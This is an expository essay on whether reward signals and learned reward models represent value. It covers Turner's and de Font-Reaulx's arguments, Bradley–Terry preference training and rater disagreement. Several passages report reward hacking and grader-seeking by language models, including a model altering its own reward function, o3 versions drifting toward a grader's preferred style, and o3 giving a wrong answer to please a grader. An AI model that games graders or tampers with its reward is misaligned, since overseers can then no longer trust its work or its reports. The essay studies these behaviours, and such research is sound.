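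The sizes of rewards can still be meaningful. Averaged over many actions, the update moves the weights in the direction that most increases expected return, so the training process does optimise reward even if the trained network doesn't. A designer who gives a rescue robot a reward of 10 for finding a person and 1 for finding a dog has expressed a priority. But designers also add small rewards for intermediate steps, such as approaching a door, to speed up learning rather than to express a priority. This is called *reward shaping*, and Turner considers it the most prominent counterexample to the idea that reward encodes what someone ultimately wants.

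In the discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), the essayist Gwern gives an example of a network that pursues reward. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left. If someone swaps the levers, it keeps choosing left until further training slowly undoes the habit. A second network has a memory, receives the history of its rewards, and is trained through repeated swaps. After a swap, it chooses wrongly perhaps five times and then changes levers, although its weights stay the same. So a method in which reward only adjusts weights can produce a network that acts to get reward. This network uses past rewards as evidence only of which lever will give the next reward.

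AlphaGo plans ahead by searching for moves with high estimated values, so it seems fair to say that it aims at winning. But even planning systems usually evaluate plans with a learned value function rather than the actual reward function, as *Reward Function Design* points out.

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, published in December 2025, Turner withdrew one of his earlier arguments. He had assumed that a system would form other motives before it knew anything about reward. But language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning starts, so training could reinforce thoughts about it. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that would reliably skip the task if it could get the reward anyway, and that interferes with the reward signal to do so. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model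 altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the researchers had gradually led it towards doing this.

Højmark and colleagues have since tested whether models act on their beliefs about reward. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the programs that grade code reward one style of writing loops, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers a second style. The other copy's documents reverse this. If each copy writes loops in the style its grader rewards, then beliefs about the grader are influencing the code. The researchers applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run, before any safety training. The models increasingly favoured the grader's preferred style as training went on, while their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.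 As a check, the researchers tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks earns reward. It doesn't contradict Turner's prediction, since the models followed a grader's preferences and did not tamper with a signal. The test also doesn't distinguish caring about the grader's approval from seeking it for some other purpose. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that motives close to reward-seeking may be as plausible as caring about reward itself.

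Even if we confirmed that a model seeks reward, we would learn little about whether it represents anything as good. A user asked one late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. To do this, it had to represent what the grader rewarded, but it did not have to represent 4 as a good answer.

In *Two notions of a goal* (2025), de Font-Reaulx agrees with Turner that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but he thinks reward does more than shape their habits. He distinguishes an agent's *target states*, such as eating an ice cream, from its *success metric*, the quantity by which it represents how valuable a state is. An agent that keeps learning has to choose between a café it knows and a new one that might be better, so it needs a common measure for the ice cream it can count on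 and the information it might gain. This argument doesn't extend to a language model whose training has ended, because such a model no longer updates its estimates of what brings reward. The argument also leaves open whether the measure is the reward signal itself or something the signal indicates.

### Reward as evidence

In his Amherst talk, de Font-Reaulx argues for the second possibility. He starts from two requirements for whatever plays the role of reward in people. It should be simple enough for an innate signal to carry, since it has to drive learning from early on, and it should be what people are ultimately trying to achieve.

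If reward is the innate signal produced by food, sex or injury, it can drive learning. But then love and science are only ways of triggering the signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it directly. If reward is the achievement of adult goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, it looks more like something worth pursuing. But people acquire those goals by learning, so achieving them can't be the reward that first drives that learning.

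De Font-Reaulx's solution, *evidentialism*, is that the innate signal drives learning by providing evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls *basic value*. The mind represents and tries to obtain basic value, not the signal. He models this on vision, in which light from an object produces a signal in the retina that the visual system uses to represent the object's distance. The retinal signal changes the representation, but the representation is about distance, not the retina.

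The mathematics adds to the usual framework a parameter θ (theta), which the agent can't observe. This parameter determines the basic value uθ(s, a, s′) of going from state s to state s′ by action a. After each step the agent receives an observation o, whose probability depends on what happened and on θ. The agent can keep a probability for each hypothesis about θ, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and average the values that the hypotheses imply.

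Suppose an agent thinks a berry is equally likely to have a basic value of 4 or 0. It eats one and gets a pleasant signal, which is four times as likely if the value is 4 as it is if the value is 0. The probability that the value is 4 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the expected value of a berry rises from 2 to 3.2.

An agent doesn't need Bayes' rule to learn about basic value. It can put the observation where the reward used to go in the temporal-difference update. De Font-Reaulx points out that the estimates still converge on the true values if the signal is *unbiased*, meaning that for each step it equals the basic value on average:

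E[oₜ₊₁ | s, a, s′] = uθ(s, a, s′)

(The proof also assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state.) If a meal has a basic value of 3, signals of 1, 5, 2 and 4 are all wrong, but their errors cancel out. They don't cancel if the signal is systematically misleading. In his example, healthy eating has basic value but the signal responds to sugar. If a cake worth 1 gives signals that average 5, the agent's estimate will settle near 5, and eating more cake won't correct it.

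The new update differs from the old one only in one letter. A programmer who wanted to predict noisy rewards and one who wanted to estimate basic value from noisy evidence would write the same code and get the same numbers. When the signal is unbiased, the estimates are accurate on both interpretations. In the case of the cake, however, 5 is a correct forecast of the signal but a serious overestimate of basic value. Whether the system has made a mistake depends on whether it represents the signal or basic value, and nothing in the update determines which.

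A comparison with vision suggests what might make reward evidence of value. We judge distance from the difference between our two eyes' images, from movement and from touch. We can discount a cue that conflicts with the others, which is part of the reason for saying that the visual system represents distance rather than a pattern on the retina. De Font-Reaulx thinks people can discount reward signals in a similar way. For example, someone who wants a donut can want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having to eat it and feel ill.

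*Wireheading* means triggering one's own reward signal directly instead of getting what normally causes it. De Font-Reaulx compares the resulting signal to an optical illusion, which we can set aside once we know its source. An agent that wants basic value would gain nothing from producing misleading evidence about it. This seems right for an agent that understands where its signals come from. But an agent that only runs the temporal-difference update would raise its value estimate for triggering the signal each time it did so. Knowing how the signal arises is what protects an agent from wireheading, and the convergence result doesn't require that knowledge.

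An evidentialist also has to explain where the evidence against a reward signal comes from. In the discussion of *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, which defends a related view, a commenter imagines a sadist who feels good when he hurts people but doesn't want to hurt them. An evidentialist can say that the sadist treats the good feeling as misleading, but the sadist needs a reason to distrust it. If everything he knows about value comes from reward signals, he can use some of them to correct others, as we correct one glance by looking again, but he can't detect an error that runs through all of them. Either the signals are right on the whole or people have some other source of information about value, which an evidentialist would need to identify.

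De Font-Reaulx denies that talk of true values commits him to *moral realism*, the view that there are facts about what is good that don't depend on anyone's opinion. On his account, basic value is whatever in the mind regulates motivation in proportion to its size. If a person called Kurt optimises for holiness, we can explain everything he does by saying that he represents some things as holier than others, even if nothing in the world is holy.

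Kurt's case shows that a mind can represent a property that nothing has, so a system could in principle represent things as good even if nothing is good. But the convergence result doesn't apply to Kurt. Estimates approach the true values when the signal is unbiased, and if nothing is holy, there are no true degrees of holiness for a signal to match. De Font-Reaulx can explain the psychology without realism, but then he can't always promise that learning leads to the truth. His definition also fits any quantity that moves an agent in proportion to its size, whether or not we would call it goodness. Anyone who thinks that quantity is goodness will probably need something like the attitude view.

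### Where animals get their rewards

A forest doesn't award points as a video game does, a problem that Juechems and Summerfield call the "reward paradox" in *Where does value come from?* (2019). The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensory observations, and an animal has to infer how valuable they are. Standard theory assumes instead that the environment gives the animal a reward through a separate channel.

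They suggest that animals compute reward from their own needs. The brain represents the body's current state and a desired state, or *setpoint*, and the reward for a step is the reduction in the distance between them:

Rₜ₊₁ = δₜ − δₜ₊₁

where δ (delta) is the distance. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. By Pythagoras's theorem it is 5 units from its setpoint. One unit of water reduces the distance to about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. The animal should therefore drink first, and once it has enough water, more will bring no reward.

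Juechems and Summerfield extend this to setpoints that people learn, for money, status or a career. They cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even when customers are plentiful. In one of their experiments, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to how many they had of the scarcer animal. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. They note that both animals ultimately counted toward money, which limits what the experiment can show about separate needs.

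On this account a reward, unlike a bare input, can be mistaken, because it depends on the animal's estimate of its own state, which may be wrong. Hungry animals will also drink saccharin solution, which contains no nourishment. Juechems and Summerfield treat this as a limit on their theory, since some things seem to be rewarding just because animals like them. An evidentialist could instead call the sweetness misleading evidence of food.

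Getting closer to a setpoint isn't the same as getting something good. In their model, one goal can dominate all the others, as getting a drug does in addiction, and the addict's next dose then brings a large reward. De Font-Reaulx classes their view with those that identify reward with achieving goals, and asks how people learn new setpoints if learning already requires a target. Sripada's account of attachments, in which innate likings gradually produce new goals, might be part of an answer, but it leaves those likings as the final standard.

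### Do artificial systems treat reward as evidence?

*AI Alignment and Human Reward*, following the computer scientist Andrew Barto, explains that in standard reinforcement learning the agent receives the reward signal as an input, whereas an animal has to generate its own from what it perceives. AlphaGo's reward follows directly from the rules of Go, so the signal has no noise and the system has no further quantity to estimate from it.

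Designers treat other rewards as evidence of value. A company that trains a model to write software may give a reward of 1 when the code passes a set of tests. The engineers know that bad code sometimes passes, so they treat the reward as fallible evidence that the code is good. That doesn't mean the model does too. It would need to represent the quality of the code separately from the test result, and give the result less weight when it had reason to think the tests were faulty. The policy-gradient update doesn't require the model to do either of these things.

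Researchers have designed systems that come closer. De Font-Reaulx cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward function without knowing what it is and treats the person's behaviour as evidence of it. He also cites work by Everitt and colleagues (2017) on agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. Such systems explicitly estimate a hidden quantity, so they can be wrong about it even when they predict the signal correctly. But the cooperative robot is estimating what a particular person wants, so if she wants something bad, an accurate robot will give it a high value.

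We have some reason to read rewards as evidence of value in animals that can discount a misleading pleasure, but none in the plain temporal-difference and policy-gradient systems that engineers mostly build. The difference is in how the system models its signals, and a designer could build a machine that models them as those animals do.

### Values in the way an agent divides up its options

All these accounts look for valuing in reward or in estimates based on it. Aronowitz thinks that in people, some valuing lies in the *state space*, the set of situations and actions that an agent distinguishes when it plans. In Aronowitz's example, Masha has lost her faith but still distinguishes meat from dairy when she plans lunch.

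Imagine three robots in a hedge maze. One trims the hedges and has to represent their height, one finds its way out and needs only a floor plan, and one clears obstacles from the paths and has to represent their weight. Someone who saw only their state spaces could probably guess which robot had which job. But the designer chose the rewards first and then looked for the simplest state space that would let each robot earn them. Aronowitz accepts that the state space of such a robot merely reflects its values, all of which are in the reward.

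The ways people divide up experience have other sources. In an experiment Aronowitz describes, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Masha's categories come from commitments she has given up. Her current rewards didn't produce these categories and can't be used to predict them, so Aronowitz concludes that the categories are part of what Masha values rather than a reflection of it.

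Another of her characters, Hamza, always picks the option that he thinks will help birds most. When he buys windows, he compares only single and double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating does more to protect birds. If his values are all in his rewards, he cares fully about birds and has planned badly. If he regularly overlooks distinctions that matter to birds, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent, and he could become consistent either by changing how he plans or by caring less. Her view explains why we sometimes doubt that a person cares about something he never takes into account, though some readers will think Hamza is just careless.

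A language model may be more like Masha than like the robots. In the formal description, its states are only strings of text, but the network learned many of its distinctions from human writing before it received any reward, and nobody could infer them from the later rewards. They might include the distinction between a cruel remark and a kind one. That distinction matters a great deal to people, but drawing it doesn't rank one remark above the other, just as asking "meat or dairy?" doesn't rank one food above the other.

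## What a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model has to rank a kind remark against a cruel one as well as tell them apart, and it learns the ranking from people who compare responses. Its scores might therefore represent how good the responses are, or only which ones those people prefer.

### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, whom it chose with a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from language models. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The training data covered about 33,000 prompts.

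The contractors followed written guidelines on what makes a response helpful, truthful and harmless. In the version for the final evaluations, they were to decide borderline cases by asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help with the task.

A reward model starts as a language model, which ends in a layer that gives a number to every possible next token. Engineers replace this layer with one that gives a single number for the whole response. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the usual training procedure from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used since 1952 to turn the results of contests into ratings. If two responses to a prompt have scores rᵢ and rⱼ, the probability that a rater prefers response i is

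P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Here σ (sigma) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 differ by 1.5, so raters should prefer the first response about 82 percent of the time. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same probability because only the difference matters, so the scale has no natural zero point.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the *loss*. For one comparison it is

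loss = −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected response)

With the 82 percent prediction, the loss is 0.20 if the rater did prefer the first response and 1.70 if the rater preferred the second. Over many comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the predicted proportions match the actual ones. Ouyang and colleagues accordingly describe the difference between two scores as the *log odds* that a rater will prefer one response to the other. (In the example, the odds are 82 to 18, and the logarithm of 82/18 is about 1.5.)

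Lambert writes that reward models give the probability that a text is "of high quality", by which Lambert means that it is the chosen answer in a comparison. Like Sutton and Barto's definition of "how good it is", this definition does not itself use evaluative language.

OpenAI used the trained reward model to supply the reward for PPO. It also started the critic from the reward model's weights, so the critic began as a network that had learned to predict raters' choices and then learned to predict reward.

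### When most raters are wrong

In the case of the patient with two medicines, suppose that 70 percent of raters prefer the confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one. Let d be the score of the wrong answer minus the score of the correct one. The average loss is

L(d) = −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d)

This is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, which makes d equal to log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

| Lead of the wrong answer (d) | Predicted share preferring it | Average loss |
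|---|---|---|
| −0.85 | 30% | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73 |

A reward model that put the correct answer first would have a higher loss, so training would push it towards putting the wrong answer first. At 0.85 the model exactly predicts what raters approve of, but it ranks a harmful answer above a safe one. More comparisons from the same kinds of rater would only give a more precise estimate of the difference.

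Training corrects some mistakes. If every rater recognises the better answer but one in ten presses the wrong button, the loss is lowest when the better answer scores 2.2 higher. The wrong presses make the gap smaller, but the better answer still scores higher. Also, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so its reward model could not learn a 70–30 split among raters from any single pair. It had to generalise from similar pairs, and accuracy may predict so many choices that the model scores the accurate answer higher even where the rater chose the other one.

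The errors that survive are systematic ones, such as a general weakness for confidence, as in de Font-Reaulx's example of the cake.

InstructGPT may have had a bias of this kind. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the hedging came partly from their guidelines, which told contractors to reward epistemic humility. If so, the reward model had learned the contractors' preferences correctly, even though the answer was bad.

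One derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula seems to make the scores about quality after all. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the assumption that every response has a fixed true utility. Each rater adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and picks the one with the higher total. The difference between the two biases varies across raters, following a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Under these assumptions, the formula follows and the scores estimate the true utilities.

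But centring the distribution on zero means that the biases favour neither answer overall. On that assumption, 70 percent of raters can prefer the wrong answer about the medicines only if it really has the higher utility. So the derivation turns approval into evidence of quality by assuming that the majority is never wrong. Sun, Shen and Ton also point out that the same formula follows from other assumptions about the source of the randomness, so using it doesn't commit anyone to true utilities.

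The gap between approval and quality is less obvious when there is no correct answer. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and asks the reader which is better. Perhaps the better poem is simply the one that suitable readers prefer. Even so, a reader who prefers the first poem may decide the next day that she was taken in by its rhymes, but the reward model learns from her original choice.

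### The training signal and the intended function

The designers can reply that they built the reward model to get better answers, not to study contractors. The score is meant to track quality, and it does this badly when it ranks the wrong answer first.

Suppose a factory calibrates its thermometers against a reference thermometer that reads two degrees too high. The new thermometers match the reference perfectly, but they are wrong about the temperature rather than right about what the reference would show. Raters' choices are judgments about quality, much as the reference thermometer's readings are measurements of temperature. A reward model trained on those choices might therefore also represent quality and repeat the raters' mistakes about it.

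This is a good reply, but a Bradley–Terry score looks more like an opinion poll than a copied judgment. A rater judges that one response is better than the other, and the difference of 0.85 corresponds to 70 percent of raters making that judgment. A pollster who predicts that 70 percent of voters will support a tax cut hasn't judged the tax cut to be good, and her prediction is no less accurate if the tax cut turns out badly.

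If raters judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, then 70 votes out of 100 for a response make it almost certain that the response is better. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps the difference between the two scores at 0.85, which corresponds to 70 percent, however many votes come in at that ratio. The 70 percent is therefore correct as a prediction about raters but much too cautious as a degree of confidence that the response is better.

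It is also unclear which intention should count. Ouyang and colleagues say that they trained the reward model to predict which output their contractors would prefer, and that the procedure aligns the language model with the stated preferences of a specific group, not with any broader notion of human values. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. So the designers trained the reward model to predict judgments that they knew differed from their own standard.

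A designer's intention alone doesn't determine what a device represents either. Fairground machines meant to measure passion respond to something like the warmth of a customer's hand, and they don't represent passion just because somebody built them for that purpose. There is more reason to think a reward model represents quality, because good answers do tend to get higher scores, but the waiter's prices also tend to rise with quality.

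Whether the score represents what the training signal tracked or what the model was meant to measure may depend on whose representation we mean. An engineer who uses the score as a measure of quality can fairly call it wrong about the medicines, just as she can call the thermometer wrong about the weather. If we ask what the network itself has learned to represent, the answer "approval" has the advantage of explaining why the difference is 0.85 and not some other number.

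### Whose approval?

The approval reading has its own difficulty, because raters disagree. OpenAI's contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups with 72.4 percent accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6 percent. The scores therefore captured something the contractors shared, although they all worked for the same company.

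What makes a rater's label correct depends on why the designers want it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three roles for raters. If raters are an *extension* of the designers, they should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them at will. If their labels are independent *evidence*, for example that an output is harmful, designers who disagree have some reason to change their minds. If raters have the *authority* to settle a matter, as voters do, it is hard to see how the majority's label could be mistaken.

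The usual training method pools everyone's choices without recording who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information *hidden context*. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students.

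Suppose that 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 percent gain 10 units. Mentioning it benefits users by 1.2 units on average. But 80 percent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores leaving it out about 1.4 higher. The comparisons record which response each user prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them.

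Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model's scores don't always represent what most raters prefer. If raters compare every pair equally often and the network is flexible enough to give each response its best-fitting score, the scores rank responses by *Borda count*, which is the average proportion of raters who prefer a response to each of the others. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. B gets the highest score because its average is 70 percent and A's is 60 percent, even though most raters prefer A to B.

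| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score although most raters prefer A to B. If C had not been in the data, A would have scored higher than B. The scores also wrongly predict that most raters will choose B over A, so the model can be wrong about approval even after ideal training. Such a score is best described as reflecting how often raters chose a response over the alternatives in the training data.

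Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 percent pretended to rank the responses A, C, B, the average for B would fall to 40 percent and A would score highest. The majority would get the result it wanted, but the scores would misrepresent what it thought of B and C.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response, with a probability for each. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons are about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. The share of the variation in scores that the text explains, called r², was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness and 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness. It was lower, at 0.53, for a model trained on both without labels to distinguish them, which reveals the hidden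 disagreement between the two kinds of comparison.

An ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25 percent of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Using the low end of each range reduced this to 13 percent in one version of the method. A wide range is a useful sign that raters disagree, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make. If every rater were misled by the confident answer about the medicines, the range would be narrow and the score high.

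### Raters who look ahead

Even a single, consistent rater may not be judging what engineers assume they are. The standard method for learning rewards assumes that people compare the rewards in two pieces of behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that people also consider where the behaviour leads.

Two walkers each start five steps from an exit and receive a reward of −1 per step. One takes two steps towards the exit and the other takes two steps away from it. Both have collected −2, but nearly everyone would say the first is doing better. Knox and colleagues explain this by *regret*, the amount by which behaviour lowers the best achievable return. At the start, the best achievable return is −5. The first walker can still achieve it, so her regret is 0. The second walker is now seven steps away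 and can get at best −9 in total, so his regret is 4.

If people choose by regret, the usual loss teaches the network the *optimal advantage* of each action, not its reward:

A\*(s, a) = q\*(s, a) − v\*(s)

Here q\* and v\* are the action value and state value under the best policy. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. Each step towards the exit therefore has an advantage of 0 and each step away has −2, although the reward for every step is −1. Using the exact optimal advantage as if it were reward still leads a system to the best policies, which may partly explain why the method works well in practice. Errors in the learned advantage can lead it to worse policies.

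Knox and colleagues apply the argument to chatbots. A question such as "Which medicines do you take?" doesn't help the patient by itself, but a rater may prefer it because of the answer it will make possible. Developers usually treat each response as if the conversation ended there, which makes sense if the score already accounts for what comes later. The score would then represent how far a response falls short of the best one available, which is closer to how people criticise decisions than a reward is. The score would still depend on what raters expect to happen next.

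Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a problem that arises when people look ahead as they compare behaviour. In one example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and her choice is the same either way. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a piece of behaviour by its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends. They prove that if engineers fit a reward for each state to enough comparisons between single steps, the learned reward equals the state's value plus a constant. A state can therefore get a high learned reward just because it leads to good things, even if it isn't good in itself.

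Marklund and colleagues prove that, in an environment with three states, mixing even a little value into the learned reward can lead a system to behave in the way that earns the least true reward. Suppose that a day of ordinary life has a true reward of 0, filling in a visa form has a reward of −1, and a holiday has a reward of 100. Each holiday requires a form first and is followed by about 100 days of ordinary life, so going on holiday whenever possible earns about 1 a day. If the learned reward for filling in a form is 5, because forms lead to holidays, a system can collect 5 a day by filling in forms for ever. Its true reward is then −1 a day, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to be messier than their definition allows.

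The optimal advantage doesn't have this problem, because it subtracts the value of the system's current state. Staying with the forms gets a negative number, since moving on to the holiday would be better. Yet when two steps start from the same state, that state's value cancels out of the comparison, so Knox's raters and Marklund's raters would make the same choices. Those choices fit both a function that leads to the best behaviour and one that leads to the worst. Which one the engineers get depends on whether they attach the numbers to actions or to states.

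People usually know whether they value something for itself or for what it leads to, and they lose interest in something they value only as a means when it stops working. Alice, who eats vegetables only for her health, would stop if she learned that they did nothing for it. But if raters like references because they usually indicate accuracy, a reward model may give a high score to any answer with references, even if the references are made up.

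### Reward models that write their reasons

*Generative reward models* write a critique of the responses and then a verdict, such as "Response A is better". If "better" has its ordinary meaning there, then when a model rates the wrong answer about the medicines as better, its verdict is false, no matter how many raters agree.

The comparison with opinion polls also no longer applies. Developers usually train these models with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the human label and 0 when it doesn't. If 70 percent of labels favour the wrong answer, a model that names it every time gets an average reward of 0.7, while one that names it 70 percent of the time gets only 0.58. So training favours a plain verdict that agrees with the majority, even when the majority is wrong, and this looks more like a copied judgment than a forecast.

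But a machine can produce an evaluative word without evaluating anything. A vending machine that prints "Excellent choice!" on every receipt hasn't assessed the purchase, even though the words have their ordinary meaning. A language model has at least learned the word "better" from text in which people give reasons for calling things better. If such reasons determine its verdicts, it is partly like Gregory's traveller, who thinks about the sights and the food.

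Some models also apply a rubric. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses one for science questions that gives correctness 40 percent of the weight, following instructions 25 percent, completeness 20 percent and clarity 15 percent. A response that wins on correctness and clearly loses on everything else therefore loses overall, by 60 to 40. A person who saw this might decide that correctness should count for more. A model that only applies the rubric can misjudge whether a response is clear, but not how much clarity matters.

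Several teams have measured how well models' written reasons support their verdicts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with human ones. The critiques were flawed in 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44 percent of a small specialised reward model's. Correct answers to mathematics problems seldom came with faulty reasoning. The team attributes the difference to guessing, which is right half the time when a model chooses between two responses but rarely when a mathematics problem has many possible answers.

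Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give an example in which somebody has frozen during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and the other is clinical. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic one, but its reason is that the response uses bullet points. On a set of human comparisons called HelpSteer3, the proportion of correct verdicts with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation ranged from 5.6 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 59 percent for a specialised model, RRM-32B. (Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the references and judged the matches, so its own figure is probably flattering.)

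RRM-32B and another model, Qwen3-14B, chose the right response about equally often, but Qwen3-14B's reasons failed to match in only 40 percent of cases. Lai and colleagues used each of them to train a language model. The reward rose in both runs, but the language model trained with RRM-32B got much worse at its tasks while the other kept improving. We would expect this if RRM-32B's verdicts depended on superficial features.

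Stronger models don't always share people's reasons either. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks human explanations into separate points and counts how many appear in each of 19 models' top five reasons. The best models reproduced only about 40 percent of the points. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response. O3 pointed out that the other response broke the limit, while o3-mini cited the chosen response's emoji and the words "Under 100 Characters" in its heading.

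These figures partly measure agreement with people, and a reason can be good even if nobody else mentioned it. Sun, Bai and colleagues instead checked whether the claims in a critique were true of the responses and whether the verdict followed from them. Training on these assessments reduced the share of critiques with a non sequitur from 21.5 to 3.3 percent. They also changed an important point in responses and checked whether the critique's assessment of that point changed. For a small Llama model, it changed in 64.5 percent of cases before the training and 88.9 percent after.

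Before training, the same Llama model gave the same verdict only 61 percent of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. Training raised this to 74 percent, so the order still affected about a quarter of its verdicts, although no critique would give the order as a reason. Sun, Bai and colleagues caution that written reasons may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. A model could choose a response because it is longer and then write a critique that fits the evidence and the verdict. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the reasons before the model gives its verdict and see whether the verdict changes.

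## What reward models score highest and lowest when tested

Some reward models output only a number, without an explanation, but researchers can have them score every possible short answer and see which rank highest and lowest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with ten open reward models, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a complete response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's about 128,000, including pieces of words, emoji and fragments of code.

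### The greatest thing ever

The smallest Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as your own), "wonder" and "HOPE". It gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, such as "murderers". A Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of code, along with "homosexuals".

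Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with two lists of words that experts had rated for emotional tone. Positive words scored higher than negative ones. In eight of the ten models, scores differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones.

Common words also scored higher, although being common doesn't make a word a better answer. For the "greatest thing" prompt, the link between a word's frequency and its score was statistically significant in eight models, and in five after the researchers controlled for emotional tone. Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect is left over from the underlying language model, which was trained to predict text and therefore assigns common words higher probability.

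### The worst thing ever

These results don't by themselves show that the models represent love and freedom as good and murder as bad, because the scores depend on the prompt. When Christian and colleagues asked "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?", negative words scored higher. They then subtracted each token's score under this prompt from its score under a "best thing ever" prompt. Joy, happiness and kindness were among the words with the highest differences, as was pizza in two models. War, cancer and genocide were among those with the lowest.

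"War" gets different scores under the two prompts because a reward model rates a response as an answer to its prompt, and "war" is a terrible answer to "greatest thing ever" but a sensible answer to the other prompt. The higher score doesn't mean the model approves of war, just as a history teacher who gives full marks for "the Black Death" as an example of a medieval catastrophe doesn't approve of plague. The top tokens under "greatest thing ever" look like a list of what the model values only because the right answer to that prompt is something good.

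So the score could represent the goodness of the response, but not the goodness of the thing the response names. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) interprets a positive reward as the amount of goodness of an action in a particular state. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the response, so a high score for "war" would mean that "war" is a good thing to say here. Raters also choose between responses, so we can't use the contrast between the prompts to determine whether the score represents the response's goodness or the raters' approval of it.

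The history teacher does have to know that the Black Death was a catastrophe. Similarly, a reward model that ranks "war" low under one prompt and high under the other must contain some information about which things are bad, or at least which things people call bad. The model computes the score from that information and the question. If anything in the network represents war as bad, it is probably an internal state that feeds into the score, not the score itself.

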